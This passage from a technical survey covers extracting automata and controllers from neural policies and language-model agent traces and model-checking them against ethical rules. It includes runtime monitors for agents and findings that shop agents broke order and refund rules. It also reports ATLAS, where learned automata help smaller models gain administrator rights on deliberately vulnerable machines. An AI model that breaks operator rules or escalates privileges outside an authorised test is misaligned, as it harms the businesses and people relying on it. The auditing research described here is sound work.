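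Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, but it never produced a usable automaton. After about three minutes L* proposed one with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned. Such a run would still help an auditor, because each counterexample is a specific history on which the auditor can check the network's behaviour directly.

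L* also treats every answer as exact, so it is poorly suited to policies that choose actions at random. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to networks that output probabilities by comparing conditional probabilities and ignoring differences within a set tolerance.

### Merging recorded histories

LEXPOP, a system by Hudák and colleagues, trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, runs it for about a million steps and records only the observations and actions. Methods like this treat the network as a black box and do not need its hidden states, so researchers can also apply them to agents built on language models. LEXPOP can turn the record into a controller in two ways.

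One is Alergia, an algorithm from 1994. It first arranges the runs in a prefix tree, where runs with the same beginning share a path until they differ, so each node represents one history. Alergia then compares pairs of nodes. It tests whether the network acted differently after the two histories, repeats the test on the nodes that follow, and merges the pair if it finds no significant difference. In the robot's tree, histories without a flash would merge into one memory node and histories with a flash into another. Finally, Alergia estimates the probabilities of actions and memory updates from the counts.

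Hudák and colleagues use a chi-squared test for these comparisons instead of the usual test based on Hoeffding bounds. The chi-squared test distinguishes nodes better but produces slightly larger controllers. If the network behaves like a finite-state controller, Alergia recovers an equivalent one in the limit of infinite data. With limited data, the test can miss a real difference between a common history and a rare one, and Alergia then merges them.

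### A surrogate network with a fixed number of nodes

LEXPOP's other method trains a second network that already has the form of a controller. Hudák and colleagues designed it to avoid three weaknesses they see in quantized bottlenecks: the number of possible codes grows exponentially with B, memory updates can't be random, and ignoring the rounding step biases the training gradients. The second network, called a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), has one memory unit per controller node. At each step it scores every node and converts the scores into probabilities of moving to each node.

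Picking one node at random would block gradient descent, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the pick unchanged. SIG uses a smooth substitute during training:

y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

Here p is the vector of scores, g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities. At a high temperature τ, y is a blend of several nodes. As τ approaches zero, y approaches a single node, drawn with the correct probability. Training gradually lowers the temperature while the surrogate learns to predict the recorded actions.

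The engineers extract the controller by feeding the trained surrogate every combination of node and observation and recording its probabilities for the action and the next node. They then delete unreachable nodes. Unlike a table of recorded transitions, the result has no empty cells, which suits a model checker. However, the surrogate extrapolates the entries for combinations absent from the record, and the original network might act differently there. SIG also lets engineers cap the number of nodes in advance, whereas the size of an Alergia controller depends on the data, but SIG lacks Alergia's convergence guarantee.

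The recorded policy differs slightly from the trained one. In many of the benchmarks, some actions are illegal in some states, and during training the simulator replaced illegal choices with random legal ones. For extraction, Hudák and colleagues removed illegal actions from the policy before sampling, which made extraction more stable and changed performance slightly. An auditor would want the record to come from the exact policy in use.

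### How the controllers compare with existing solvers

Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for controllers directly in the POMDP. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem. LEXPOP took about 23 minutes to train a network and two to eight minutes to extract a controller. The last three rows of the table below give the probability of reaching a goal and the others give total reward, so higher is better in every row. The controllers' values are exact, while the neural policy's are estimates from simulation. LEXPOP's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

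| Benchmark | States | SAYNT | Neural policy | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 nodes) | 8.54 (3 nodes) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6 nodes) | −48.70 (3 nodes) |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5 nodes) | −7.70 (3 nodes) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11 nodes) | −12.71 (3 nodes) |
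| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6 nodes) | 0.99 (3 nodes) |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 nodes) | 0.84 (3 nodes) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 (3 nodes) |

Both kinds of LEXPOP controller beat SAYNT on the five largest problems. On maze-10 the difference was not significant, and on rocks-16 SAYNT was clearly better. SAYNT does better on small models because it can fully use its knowledge of the model, but on large ones it hardly improves on its first, memoryless policy. The SIG controllers have three nodes, the maximum allowed. Their small size makes them quicker to verify than Alergia controllers, which took up to six times as long.

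A controller with three nodes kept nearly all of the neural policy's value, which is a strong result for anyone who wants to deploy it. The result is less useful to an auditor, because Hudák and colleagues judge the extraction mainly by comparing values, and two policies with equal values can still act differently.

Extraction reduced performance more when one policy had to work in many environments. In a second set of tests, each problem consisted of between 140 and 12,000 variants of a POMDP, and the score was the value in the worst variant. The tests compared LEXPOP with RFPG, which improves a controller step by step against the worst variant. LEXPOP did significantly better with at least one extraction method on five of the seven problems and worse on the two smallest. The widest margin was on a problem with moving obstacles, where the average scores were −86.86 for SIG and −2,113.79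 for RFPG. Part of that margin arose because RFPG's computational demands forced the researchers to limit it to a single node on this problem.

On a large obstacle-avoidance problem, the performance gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues removed the surrogate's discrete memory and let it keep a continuous hidden state. This version performed about as well as the original network, so the loss came from the small number of nodes, not from how the surrogate learned. Limiting a controller to a few nodes makes it easy to read and check, but can remove behaviour that the network depends on.

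### When the controller fails the check

If the controller breaks the rule, the fault may lie in the network or in the extraction. Carr and colleagues built a loop that tries to identify which. Its quantized bottleneck covers only the hidden state, because their POMDPs have finitely many observations.

1. Extract a controller with B units, and therefore at most 3^B nodes.
2. Combine it with the POMDP and run the model checker. If the formula holds, stop.
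3. If it fails, use the probabilities computed by the checker to collect the critical pairs of memory node and environment state, meaning those that contribute to the failure.
4. Measure how random the controller's choice of action is in each critical pair, and take the average.
5. If the average is above a threshold η, retrain the network on more data. If not, increase B and extract again.

Step 4 measures randomness by entropy, H = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), where μ(a) is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. Entropy is 0 when the controller always picks the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. High entropy at a critical state suggests that the network never learned what to do there. Low entropy means that the controller consistently picks a wrong action, perhaps because one node covers situations that the network distinguishes, in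 which case adding nodes may help.

The 2020 paper's outline reverses the rule in step 5, adding memory when entropy is high. This looks like a mistake, because the formal definition, the worked example and the 2021 journal version all prescribe retraining when entropy is high. In the worked example, the controller has one node and always plays "up" at "blue". It fails the check, and the critical pairs combine that node with the two states from which "up" doesn't lead to the target. The entropy is 0, below the threshold of 0.5, so the loop adds a node, and the controller with two nodes passes.

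However, entropy is an imperfect guide to when more data would help. The network trained on the three sample runs plays "up" with probability 0.67 and "down" with probability 0.33 at the first "blue", an entropy of about 0.92. If that choice turned out to be critical, the rule would require more data. But the probability is split because the runs begin with different actions, so more runs of the same kind would not change the entropy.

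The mixed actions come from how Carr and colleagues produce their data. They compute a policy that satisfies the formula when it has access to the full state, run it, and record what an agent with limited observations would have received. For retraining, they start the runs from the critical states. Because the policy has access to the full state, its runs contain no examples of an agent moving just to find out where it is. Carr and colleagues accept this limitation to get a first guess quickly.

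Retraining also changes the network, so an auditor can use only the branch that adds memory. If the controller still fails with many more nodes, the auditor has reason to suspect the network and can check by replaying the critical histories on it.

In the 2020 experiments, the loop produced controllers with 2 to 16 nodes. On the largest problem, with 160,000 states, a nine-node controller avoided all obstacles and reached its target with probability 0.98, after a little over two hours of computation. An earlier method by the same researchers, which used a hand-designed memory structure, reached 0.96. The difference was larger on a maze with 38 states, where the extracted controller had five nodes and an expected cost of 23.02, compared with 11 nodes and 100.21 for the controller with hand-designed memory. Two standard POMDP solvers ran out of memory on that maze.

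On the smallest problems, the solvers found slightly better policies than the loop and took under a second, while the loop took more than a minute. Carr and colleagues say their results are within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly right for the smallest problems. On two medium-sized ones, the extracted controllers did 9% and 10% worse than the best solver's policies. Hudák and colleagues could not get the method to run, so they do not compare LEXPOP with it.

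The journal version examines how much the extra nodes help. Adding nodes raised the probability of satisfying the formula up to a point that differed between controllers. Beyond that point, the probability barely changed, while verification kept getting slower.

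## Learning automata from the traces of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database query or an email function. At each step the model receives the whole conversation so far, which can run to thousands of words, and responds in free text. The conversation has no short list of features for a decision tree to test. Almost every observation is also new, so a finite-state controller could not list them all in a table.

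Researchers learn an automaton from a language-model agent's traces, which are logs of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what the tools and users replied. They turn each step into one of a small set of symbols and learn the automaton from the symbol sequences. Because the traces include these replies, the automaton describes the agent and its environment together. Researchers can check it without a separate environment model, but it covers only the environments in which the agent produced those traces.

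### From agent steps to symbols

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) maps steps to symbols with fixed rules. If a message contains a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise the symbol comes from an action tag or a command. If the message has neither, the symbol combines the sender's role with the type of content, as in "user:text". For SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, the researchers first grouped 175 commands into seven categories such as "search" and "edit". Across twelve public datasets, the mapping produced between 6 and 42 symbols.

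The choice of symbols limits which rules anyone can check. In the customer-service traces, a customer's agreement to a request and a refusal both produce "user:text", so these symbols can't express a rule about consent. The symbol for a tool call also gives the tool's name without its arguments, so sending a record to its owner would produce the same symbol as sending it to a stranger.

Replay fitness, the usual measure of quality, doesn't reveal such losses. It is the share of a trace's symbols that the automaton can process before it needs a transition it doesn't have. When Cho and colleagues cut the SWE-agent alphabet from 18 symbols to two, fitness rose from 0.999 to 1.000, because with fewer symbols a trace is less likely to need a missing transition.

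### Directly-follows machines

Cho and colleagues have only positive examples, because traces record what an agent did, not what it would refuse to do. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough to identify an automaton in general. They therefore aim for a simpler machine that records which symbols can directly follow each symbol.

1. Arrange the symbol sequences in a prefix tree, as Alergia does.
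2. Merge all nodes that the same symbol leads to.
3. Delete every transition that occurred only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting machine has one state per symbol plus a start state, for a total of 7 to 43 states on the twelve datasets. Each machine took a fraction of a second to build. Replay fitness on held-out traces was at least 0.997. On the datasets tested, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces.

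The researchers used the machines mainly for prediction. In one experiment, they gave a language model a machine's next-step probabilities and common continuations, and asked the model to predict what the agent did next. They compared this with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that supplies typical workflows from successful runs. Accuracy was higher with the machine's information on all eight datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

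They also trained classifiers to predict whether a run would fail from data such as how often it visited each state and how many errors occurred there. On eight datasets of real runs, the AUROC was between 0.774 and 0.941. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simpler monitor, meant to stop failing SWE-agent runs early, raised its alarm about a third of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

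None of this work checked a norm. The closest case is the classification of runs in ATBench, a dataset that labels them as safe or unsafe, where the AUROC was 0.894. Such a classifier learns what unsafe runs tend to look like without anyone having to state the rule they broke. Cho and colleagues note, however, that a PCTL formula could be added to their machines.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the machines built from agents' traces more than the language model does. Machines built from one model's traces replayed the other models' traces with an average fitness between 0.962 and 0.990. A single machine built from the traces of all four models replayed each model's traces perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the models behave similarly, because that machine contains the transitions of all four. The conclusion should make an auditor cautious. If it is right,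 a model that usually follows a rule and one that often breaks it could have nearly the same machine and differ only in the transition probabilities.

### A rule about consent

Rules about the order of steps are common for agents that use tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the example that authentication must come before access to data. The rule "never send a record without consent" has the same form. A run satisfies it if every "send" comes after "consent", or if no "send" occurs.

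Suppose the mapping does have a symbol for consent. The agent has produced 50 traces of the form (consent, read, send) and 50 of the form (read, summarize), so it has never broken the rule. The prefix tree has two "read" nodes, one after "consent" and one directly after the start. A directly-follows machine merges them into one state, which leads to "send" half the time and "summarize" half the time, whatever came before.

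| Run | Share of the traces | Probability in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| consent, read, send | 50% | 25% |
| read, summarize | 50% | 25% |
| consent, read, summarize | 0% | 25% |
| read, send | 0% | 25% |

A model checker would report that the agent breaks the rule with probability 25% and return (read, send) as the counterexample, even though no trace contains that run.

This criticism applies to the machines of Cho and colleagues as published, because by their own definition each state represents only the last symbol. Two traces with the same symbols in a different order therefore end in the same state whenever their last symbols match, although Cho and colleagues claim in their discussion that such traces end in different states.

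In practice the machine can lose even more information. In the customer-service traces, the reply to any tool call has the same symbol, "tool:text", so one step after the call the machine no longer distinguishes a reply to "read" from a reply to "summarize". If "send" ever follows one of these replies in the traces, the machine allows it after all of them.

An experiment by Cho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often such gaps occur. They removed single steps from held-out traces, and the machine rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered traces, depending on the dataset. The lowest rate was for telecom support. A missing step is what turns a compliant trace into a violation of the consent rule, so an auditor should look at this test first. The near-perfect rejection of shuffled traces is much less relevant.

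Step 3 can hide a real violation, just as pruning a decision tree can. Suppose the agent once deleted a record right after reading it. Other actions also follow "read" in the traces, so step 3 removes the transition from "read" to "delete". The model checker would then report that the agent never deletes a record, although it did so in one of the traces.

### ATLAS

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) have a language model devise the symbols. They studied HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. The agent made 20 attempts on each of 12 virtual machines, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

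The language model reads the attempts and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the computer's responses. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and assigns one action category and one response category to every step. For example, when the agent lists its permissions and finds that it may run any command as administrator, the model labels the response "EXPLOITABLE_SUDO". Since the labels depend on the content of a step, this approach could also give consent and refusal different symbols. But a labelling error could then hide a violation, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels are. They also used the same language model to run the agent and to label its steps, which an auditor would probably want to avoid.

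Alergia then learns a Markov chain for each computer. Because it merges only histories with similar continuations, one label can belong to several states. In the 100 consent traces, one "read" node always leads to "send" and the other always to "summarize", so Alergia would keep them apart and the machine would not contain (read, send).

With less data the problem can return. Alergia's usual Hoeffding test treats two frequencies f₁ and f₂, observed n₁ and n₂ times, as different only if

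|f₁ − f₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α sets how strict the test is. With α = 0.05, the square root at the front is about 1.36. Eight traces of each kind are enough to separate the two "read" nodes, but with seven of each, Alergia merges them and (read, send) reappears. If 20 runs split evenly between two histories, the frequencies have to differ by more than 86 percentage points. Twenty attempts per computer are therefore few for a rule that depends on what happened earlier.

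Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to help smaller language models. In the most successful version, a program follows the chain during an attempt and suggests one next step at a time. A model with 14 billion parameters gained administrator rights in 23 of 60 attempts with this help and in 1 of 60 without it. A model with 8 billion parameters did so in 17 of 60 attempts with help and in 3 of 60 without it. They also shortened chains to explain how the agent succeeds, in one case from 57 states to 7. They did not check any norm, and they name probabilistic model checking as future work.

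### An automaton checked against rules

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked an automaton learned from agent traces against rules. A neural network sorts the agent's steps into event classes that help to predict failure, and an adapted version of Alergia merges histories with a similar risk of failure into one state. A history with consent and one without could therefore share a state if both were equally likely to fail. To check a rule, the researchers combine the automaton with a monitor, a second, smaller automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds.

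Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for a simulated online shop. One requires an order's status to permit the operation, so the agent may cancel only pending orders. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The model checker found a possible violation of every rule. The automaton could join parts of different traces into a run that never happened, as in the consent example, so the researchers compared every flagged violation with the original trace.

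After this comparison, 21 of 265 successful runs and 19 of 94 failed runs had broken at least one rule. In five of the successful runs that broke a rule, the shop's software rejected none of the agent's calls. A measure of task success alone would have missed these violations. However, the counts describe only the recorded runs, and the monitors could have produced them from the traces without the automaton. The automaton adds a map of where in a task the violations occur. The researchers also derived the rules from failures in the same set of runs, so the counts don't show how well the rules would work on new data.

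For a second group of rules, Huang and colleagues estimated the combined automaton's probabilities by replaying the traces on it. One of these rules, "no write before a detail lookup", has the same form as the consent rule. In the consent example, the monitor would split "read" into states with and without consent, and the probability of a violation would fall from 25% to zero. For the lookup rule, the model's violation probability was 18.7%, compared with a rate of 17.8% in held-out runs.

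That agreement concerns the learned event classes, which don't always match what the agent did. In one phone-support trace, the class for "write" included both restarting the phone and checking whether it could send picture messages. The check changes nothing, but the monitor counted it as a second write with no read in between. Switching on roaming, which does change the phone, counted as neither a read nor a write.

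### Transitions that nobody recorded

If the model checker reports a counterexample, comparing it with the traces can show whether it is a false alarm. A finding of no violations can't be checked this way, because the automaton has no transition for behaviour that the traces don't contain. If no trace includes "delete", the automaton automatically satisfies "never delete a record", and the proof shows only that deletion does not occur in the traces, as abstracted into symbols.

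Cho and colleagues calculate how many traces are enough to find the common transitions. If each of r transitions occurs in at least a share p of runs, then (1/p) · ln(r/δ) independent traces will include all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 traces, well below the 2,000 in the dataset. Serious violations are likely to be among the rarer transitions, and for transitions that occur in only one run in a thousand, the same formula gives about 6,900 traces. The calculation also counts a transition as found after one occurrence, but step 3 of the construction usually deletes transitions that occurred only once.

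With the automata of Huang and colleagues, an operator can at least see when a running agent does something unrecorded, because every missing transition leads to a default state that the automaton can't leave. Across 21 automata for the benchmark that includes the shop and phone-support tasks, held-out runs were in that state on only 45 of 353,871 steps. The researchers did not test the automata on unseen tasks or agents, where new behaviour is more likely.

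## Turning ethical rules into checkable formulas

A model checker takes a formula as input, but ethical rules are usually first stated in ordinary language. Translating a rule into a formula takes several decisions, and each can change the verdict even if the robot's behavior stays the same.

| Stage | Result for the delivery robot | What the engineers have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| rule in words | "The robot should keep out of the playground." | whom the rule protects, and when it applies |
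| labels on states | a set of states labelled "playground" | whether the label covers the gateway, or an empty playground at night |
| PCTL bound | P≤0.05(◇ playground) | how much risk to accept, and over what period |
| obligation | ⊗[robot s-stit: P≤0.05(◇ playground)] | what makes this something the robot ought to achieve |

The last formula means that the robot ought to see to it that the bound holds.

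Only the labels connect the formula to real playgrounds. If the engineers label only the fenced area as playground, a robot that waits in the gateway among the children satisfies the formula. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) expresses such decisions as constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. Suppose a car must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Human drivers apply this rule without noticing what they fill in, but a program needs the norm "turning right counts as proceeding" and a definition of safety, such as "moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe".

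The period a limit covers matters as much as its percentage. The operator's limit is 5% per visit to the junction. If visits are independent, a robot that enters the playground on 5% of visits and passes the junction ten times a day would enter the playground on about 40% of days.

### What happens and what ought to happen

PCTL describes what a system does. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish four statements about a car: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. A car may change lanes because it hits a slippery patch and slides across, and a car that ought to change lanes may stay where it is.

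The temporal operator "always" is a poor way to write "ought". If something is always true, it is true now, so an agent could never break an obligation written this way. The formula would also be useless after a breach, because "the cabinet is always full" contradicts "the cabinet is empty now". In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including every possible answer to what the agent should do next.

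The PCTL formula is enough for a simple audit, where the operator only wants to know whether the robot stays within the 5% limit. Deontic logic is useful for determining which duties an agent has, whether it could fulfil them, or what it should do after breaking one.

### Expected Act Utilitarian logic

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses Expected Act Utilitarian logic, a deontic logic built on top of PCTL. The logic represents the future as a tree. Each branching point is a moment at which the agent acts, and each complete path is a history whose value is the discounted sum of its rewards. An action rules out some histories, and chance determines which of the rest occurs.

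| Formula | Reading | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| [α cstit: A] | agent α sees to it that A | A holds on every history that α's current action leaves open |
| ⊗[α cstit: A] | α ought to see to it that A | every action with the highest expected value guarantees A |
| [α s-stit: A] | α has a policy that ensures A | for some policy, A holds on every history it leaves open |
| ⊗[α s-stit: A] | α has a strategic obligation to ensure A | every optimal policy ensures A |

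The "stit" in these formulas is short for "sees to it that". The strategic versions are new in the 2024 paper, and one of its examples, with one value changed here, shows why they are needed. An agent can take an action worth 7.5, or an action that leads to a second choice between an option worth 10, which brings about A, and an option worth 6.8, which doesn't. The best plan is to take the second action and then the option worth 10, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A. It has no ordinary obligation to ensure A, because the first step alone still allows the option worth 6.8. Reinforcement learning trains whole policies, so the strategic version suits it better.

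Both kinds of obligation come from the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's reward counts only time, and the short route through the playground is always faster. Every optimal policy then takes the robot through the playground, so the obligation to keep out is false and the logic yields an obligation to enter. A negative verdict therefore means that the reward doesn't give rise to the duty, not that the robot has broken one.

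In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), an agent has an obligation if the optimal policy satisfies the obligation's PCTL formula, and it meets the obligation if it acts optimally. Makarova and Abbas also consider avoiding the awkward consequence by assuming a second, unstated reward that ranks histories by how well they respect the norm. But specifying which histories deserve a high value requires a logical statement of the norm. They acknowledge that this is circular and seems to make the second reward unnecessary, although this family of logics is based on deriving duties from value.

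### Duties after a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when an agent violates another obligation. If a care robot ought to keep the medicine cabinet full but the cabinet is empty, the robot ought to order more medicine. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lists such obligations among the well-documented difficulties of standard deontic logics.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the structure as

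⊗[α s-stit: A] ∧ ¬A ⟹ ⊗[α s-stit: ○B]

where ○ means "at the next step". In their example, a drone flies over a grid in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other directions. They put a high reward on a checkpoint next to the start, which gives the drone a duty to be there after one step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground instead, it acquires a duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this, they force the drone north and test the second obligation from there.

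The second duty also comes from the reward, because returning to the start is the best way to still reach the checkpoint. A duty to warn the people below would exist only if the reward made warning them optimal. Engineers who want the logic to express duties of repair therefore have to include them in the reward or write them as separate constraints.

### The algorithm and the windy drone

The algorithm of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas takes an MDP, a starting state and a strategic obligation whose content is a PCTL formula φ.

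1. Compute the optimal policy by value iteration. This method starts with a guess of how much each state is worth and repeatedly replaces it with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, until the numbers settle.
2. Delete every transition that belongs to an action the optimal policy doesn't choose. What remains is the Markov chain that the optimal policy induces.
3. Ask the model checker Storm whether this chain satisfies φ, and return its answer.

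The definition requires every optimal policy to ensure φ, but the algorithm examines only one and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If both of the robot's routes earned the same reward and the rule picked the long one, the algorithm would confirm an obligation that does not hold under the definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose to check one policy for simplicity and note that the algorithm could be changed to check all optimal policies.

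In their main example, the drone carries a heart for transplant to a hospital. Reaching the hospital gives a reward of 10, and every other cell gives −1. The shortest way passes over a children's playground, where an accident could contaminate people with biological material. The researchers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. The optimal policy has an expected utility of 142 but almost never avoids the playground, so the drone doesn't have this obligation under their own logic. They treat it as a design requirement instead and change the policy until it satisfies the formula.

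They tried three ways of doing this. The first mixes the optimal policy with the policy that is best at avoiding the playground, and the best acceptable mixture was the avoiding policy alone. The other two adjust the action probabilities in small steps. The second method follows the average of the direction that raises utility and the direction that raises the probability of compliance. It ended with a compliance probability near 1 and a utility just under 110. The third raises the probability of compliance whenever it is below 0.75 and raises utility otherwise, which brought utility to almost 120.

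By their formula, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count this as an improvement of almost 10%. The gain of about 10 points came from letting the probability of flying over the playground rise from nearly zero to about one in four. Optimisation can use all the risk a threshold allows, so an operator who chose 0.75 as a generous safety margin would get a drone that uses up the whole margin.

A more complicated rule for the same drone shows how easily a formula can drift from its wording. The drone may fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. The published formula is

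P≥0.75(◇ playground) ⟹ P≥0.9(◇ checkpoint)

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas paraphrase the formula as a duty to avoid the playground or visit the checkpoint. But the formula is an implication, which is true whenever its first part is false, so a drone that flies over the playground on 74% of its trips and never visits the checkpoint satisfies it. A drone that crosses the playground first and has its cargo inspected afterwards also satisfies it. A formula closer to the rule's wording would limit the probability of reaching the playground before the checkpoint.

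The policy they found does avoid the playground with the intended probability, because their search used the stricter reading. They rejected the checkpoint option because its utility was under 40. The policy had no memory, so the drone couldn't switch to the fast route after the inspection. A finite-state controller with one node for "not yet inspected" and another for "inspected" would let it do so.

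### Obligations as constraints on learning

Makarova and Abbas build the constraint into policy improvement, a standard method that goes through the states and switches to a better action wherever it finds one. Their version handles rules of the form "with probability at least λ, stay in acceptable states until reaching the goal". It starts from a policy that satisfies the rule. At each state, it considers only actions from which the probability of staying in acceptable states until reaching the goal is at least λ, and switches if one of them increases utility. This method uses only the PCTL formula inside the obligation, and their main theorem doesn't use the deontic operators.

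According to the theorem, the method ends at a policy that satisfies the rule and that cannot be improved by changing a single action without breaking the rule. Better policies may still exist, but they would differ in more than one action. The method found the best policy in a sample model with four states but stopped at a worse one in a sample model with six. Random exploration helped, but when the rule also required avoiding a hazard, the best setting reached the overall optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

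The proof that every intermediate policy obeys the rule appears to have a gap, because the filter tests each state separately, but the rule applies to the probability of success from the start. Suppose a robot must reach the customer's door with probability at least 0.5. Half of its trips reach a junction, and the rest fail. At the junction, a slow action always leads to the door, and a more rewarding action leads there with probability 0.6. The filter allows the second action because 0.6 is above 0.5, but taking it lowers the probability from the start from 0.5 to 0.3. Model checking the final policy would catch this error, and Makarova and Abbas did verify their final policies.

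### What the cart-pole run checked

The largest test of the 2024 algorithm used a finite model of cart-pole with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and more than 3 million transitions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote 20 PCTL formulas and checked whether each was an obligation and whether the agent has a policy that ensures it. For the seven formulas whose times they list, checking an obligation took between 20.7 and 25 seconds, and checking whether a suitable policy exists took between 47 and 63 seconds. Checking obligations is probably faster because step 2 of the algorithm leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions.

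These times show that the method can handle a model of realistic size, but the run doesn't test any ethical rules. The labels divide the pole's angle and the cart's position into fifths, and one formula requires that the pole's angle stay in the middle fifth forever with probability at least 0.1. The paper reports only the times, not whether the formulas hold.

The abstract describes the finite models as accurate abstractions of neural decision policies. The run doesn't support that description. The model is a DAC-MDP, a type that Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, introduced for learning from recorded experience. To estimate what an action does in a given state, a DAC-MDP looks up the k most similar recorded states in which an agent took the same action. It treats the states that followed as equally likely and computes the reward as

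R(s,a) = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − C·dᵢ)

where rᵢ is a recorded reward, dᵢ is the distance to that record, and C sets the penalty for relying on distant records. Value iteration then finds the best policy for this model.

A neural network's policy can generate the recorded experience for such a model, or one of its inner layers can supply the features that determine which states count as similar. Either way, value iteration computes a new policy instead of copying the network's, and the new one may well do better. In the cart-pole run, the experience came from a random policy, so the algorithm checked the optimal policy of a model built from random behaviour. Its results would not show how any trained network acts.

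The penalty C is a technical setting with no ethical meaning, but it can also change which obligations the agent has, because the logic derives them from the optimal policy. In their cart-pole tests, Shrestha and colleagues found that policies were extremely poor with C = 0, even with 100,000 recorded transitions. With a very large C, policies from random data failed too.

Engineers could audit a surrogate with a small change to the algorithm. They would keep the actions that the extracted tree or controller chooses, rather than the optimal actions. The modified algorithm would test whether the surrogate complies with the rule, while the original tests whether maximizing the reward requires compliance.

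As of October 2026, there appears to be no preprint in which researchers extract a surrogate from a trained network and check it against an explicitly ethical rule. Bastani and colleagues checked only robustness and performance properties, including the stability of the cart-pole. The shop rules of Huang and colleagues come closest, but they are a company's policies on orders and refunds, and the automaton came from the traces of a language-model agent.

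Other researchers have checked ethical properties without this kind of extraction. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes two examples. Priya and Rao used a theorem prover to verify properties such as fairness on loan prediction and on COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending. Ghosh and Smith modelled an autonomous drone with actions classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and applied model checking. Extraction and ethical checking therefore both exist, but nobody seems to have combined them.

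### Duties for self-driving cars

Formalising a rule can reveal faults in the rule itself, even before anyone has a policy to check. In 2021, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. They used an older logic without probabilities, in which an action is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other drivers do. Two of the six rules, on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents, were too vague to formalise.

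The rule "Do not hit someone from behind" has at least two readings. In the first, the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens, and this obligation lapses once a collision becomes unavoidable. In the second, the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a collision, which means seeing to it that one happens when that outcome wasn't already certain. This obligation remains when a collision is unavoidable, but the car satisfies it trivially.

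The rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" was harder to formalize. The researchers gave each car a duty not to proceed without right-of-way, and gave the drivers as a group a duty to let someone through. The first duty replaced a more obvious version, which obliges each car either not to proceed or to have right-of-way from everyone else. Under that version, a car that skids on a wet road and can't avoid proceeding acquires a duty to make all the other drivers give way, because only the second option remains.

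The most serious result is that the proposal in effect allows self-driving cars to facilitate accidents between other cars, for example by braking repeatedly until one driver behind runs into another. The proposal makes a self-driving car responsible only for avoiding accidents that involve itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express this as permission not to refrain from facilitating an accident between two others, and in their logic, not refraining from something one could avoid is the same as doing it. The argument depends on treating "facilitate" as "see to it that the accident happens". Repeated braking usually only makes an accident more likely, and a logic without probabilities can't express that difference.

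### Rules with exceptions

Many norms are defeasible, meaning they hold unless something overrides them. In one of Neufeld's examples, a parent is driving a dying child to hospital. The speed limit still exists, but under a stronger norm, the parent ought to speed. In defeasible deontic logic, strict rules always apply, defeasible rules apply unless there is contrary evidence, and defeaters block a conclusion without establishing another. A priority order settles conflicts between rules.

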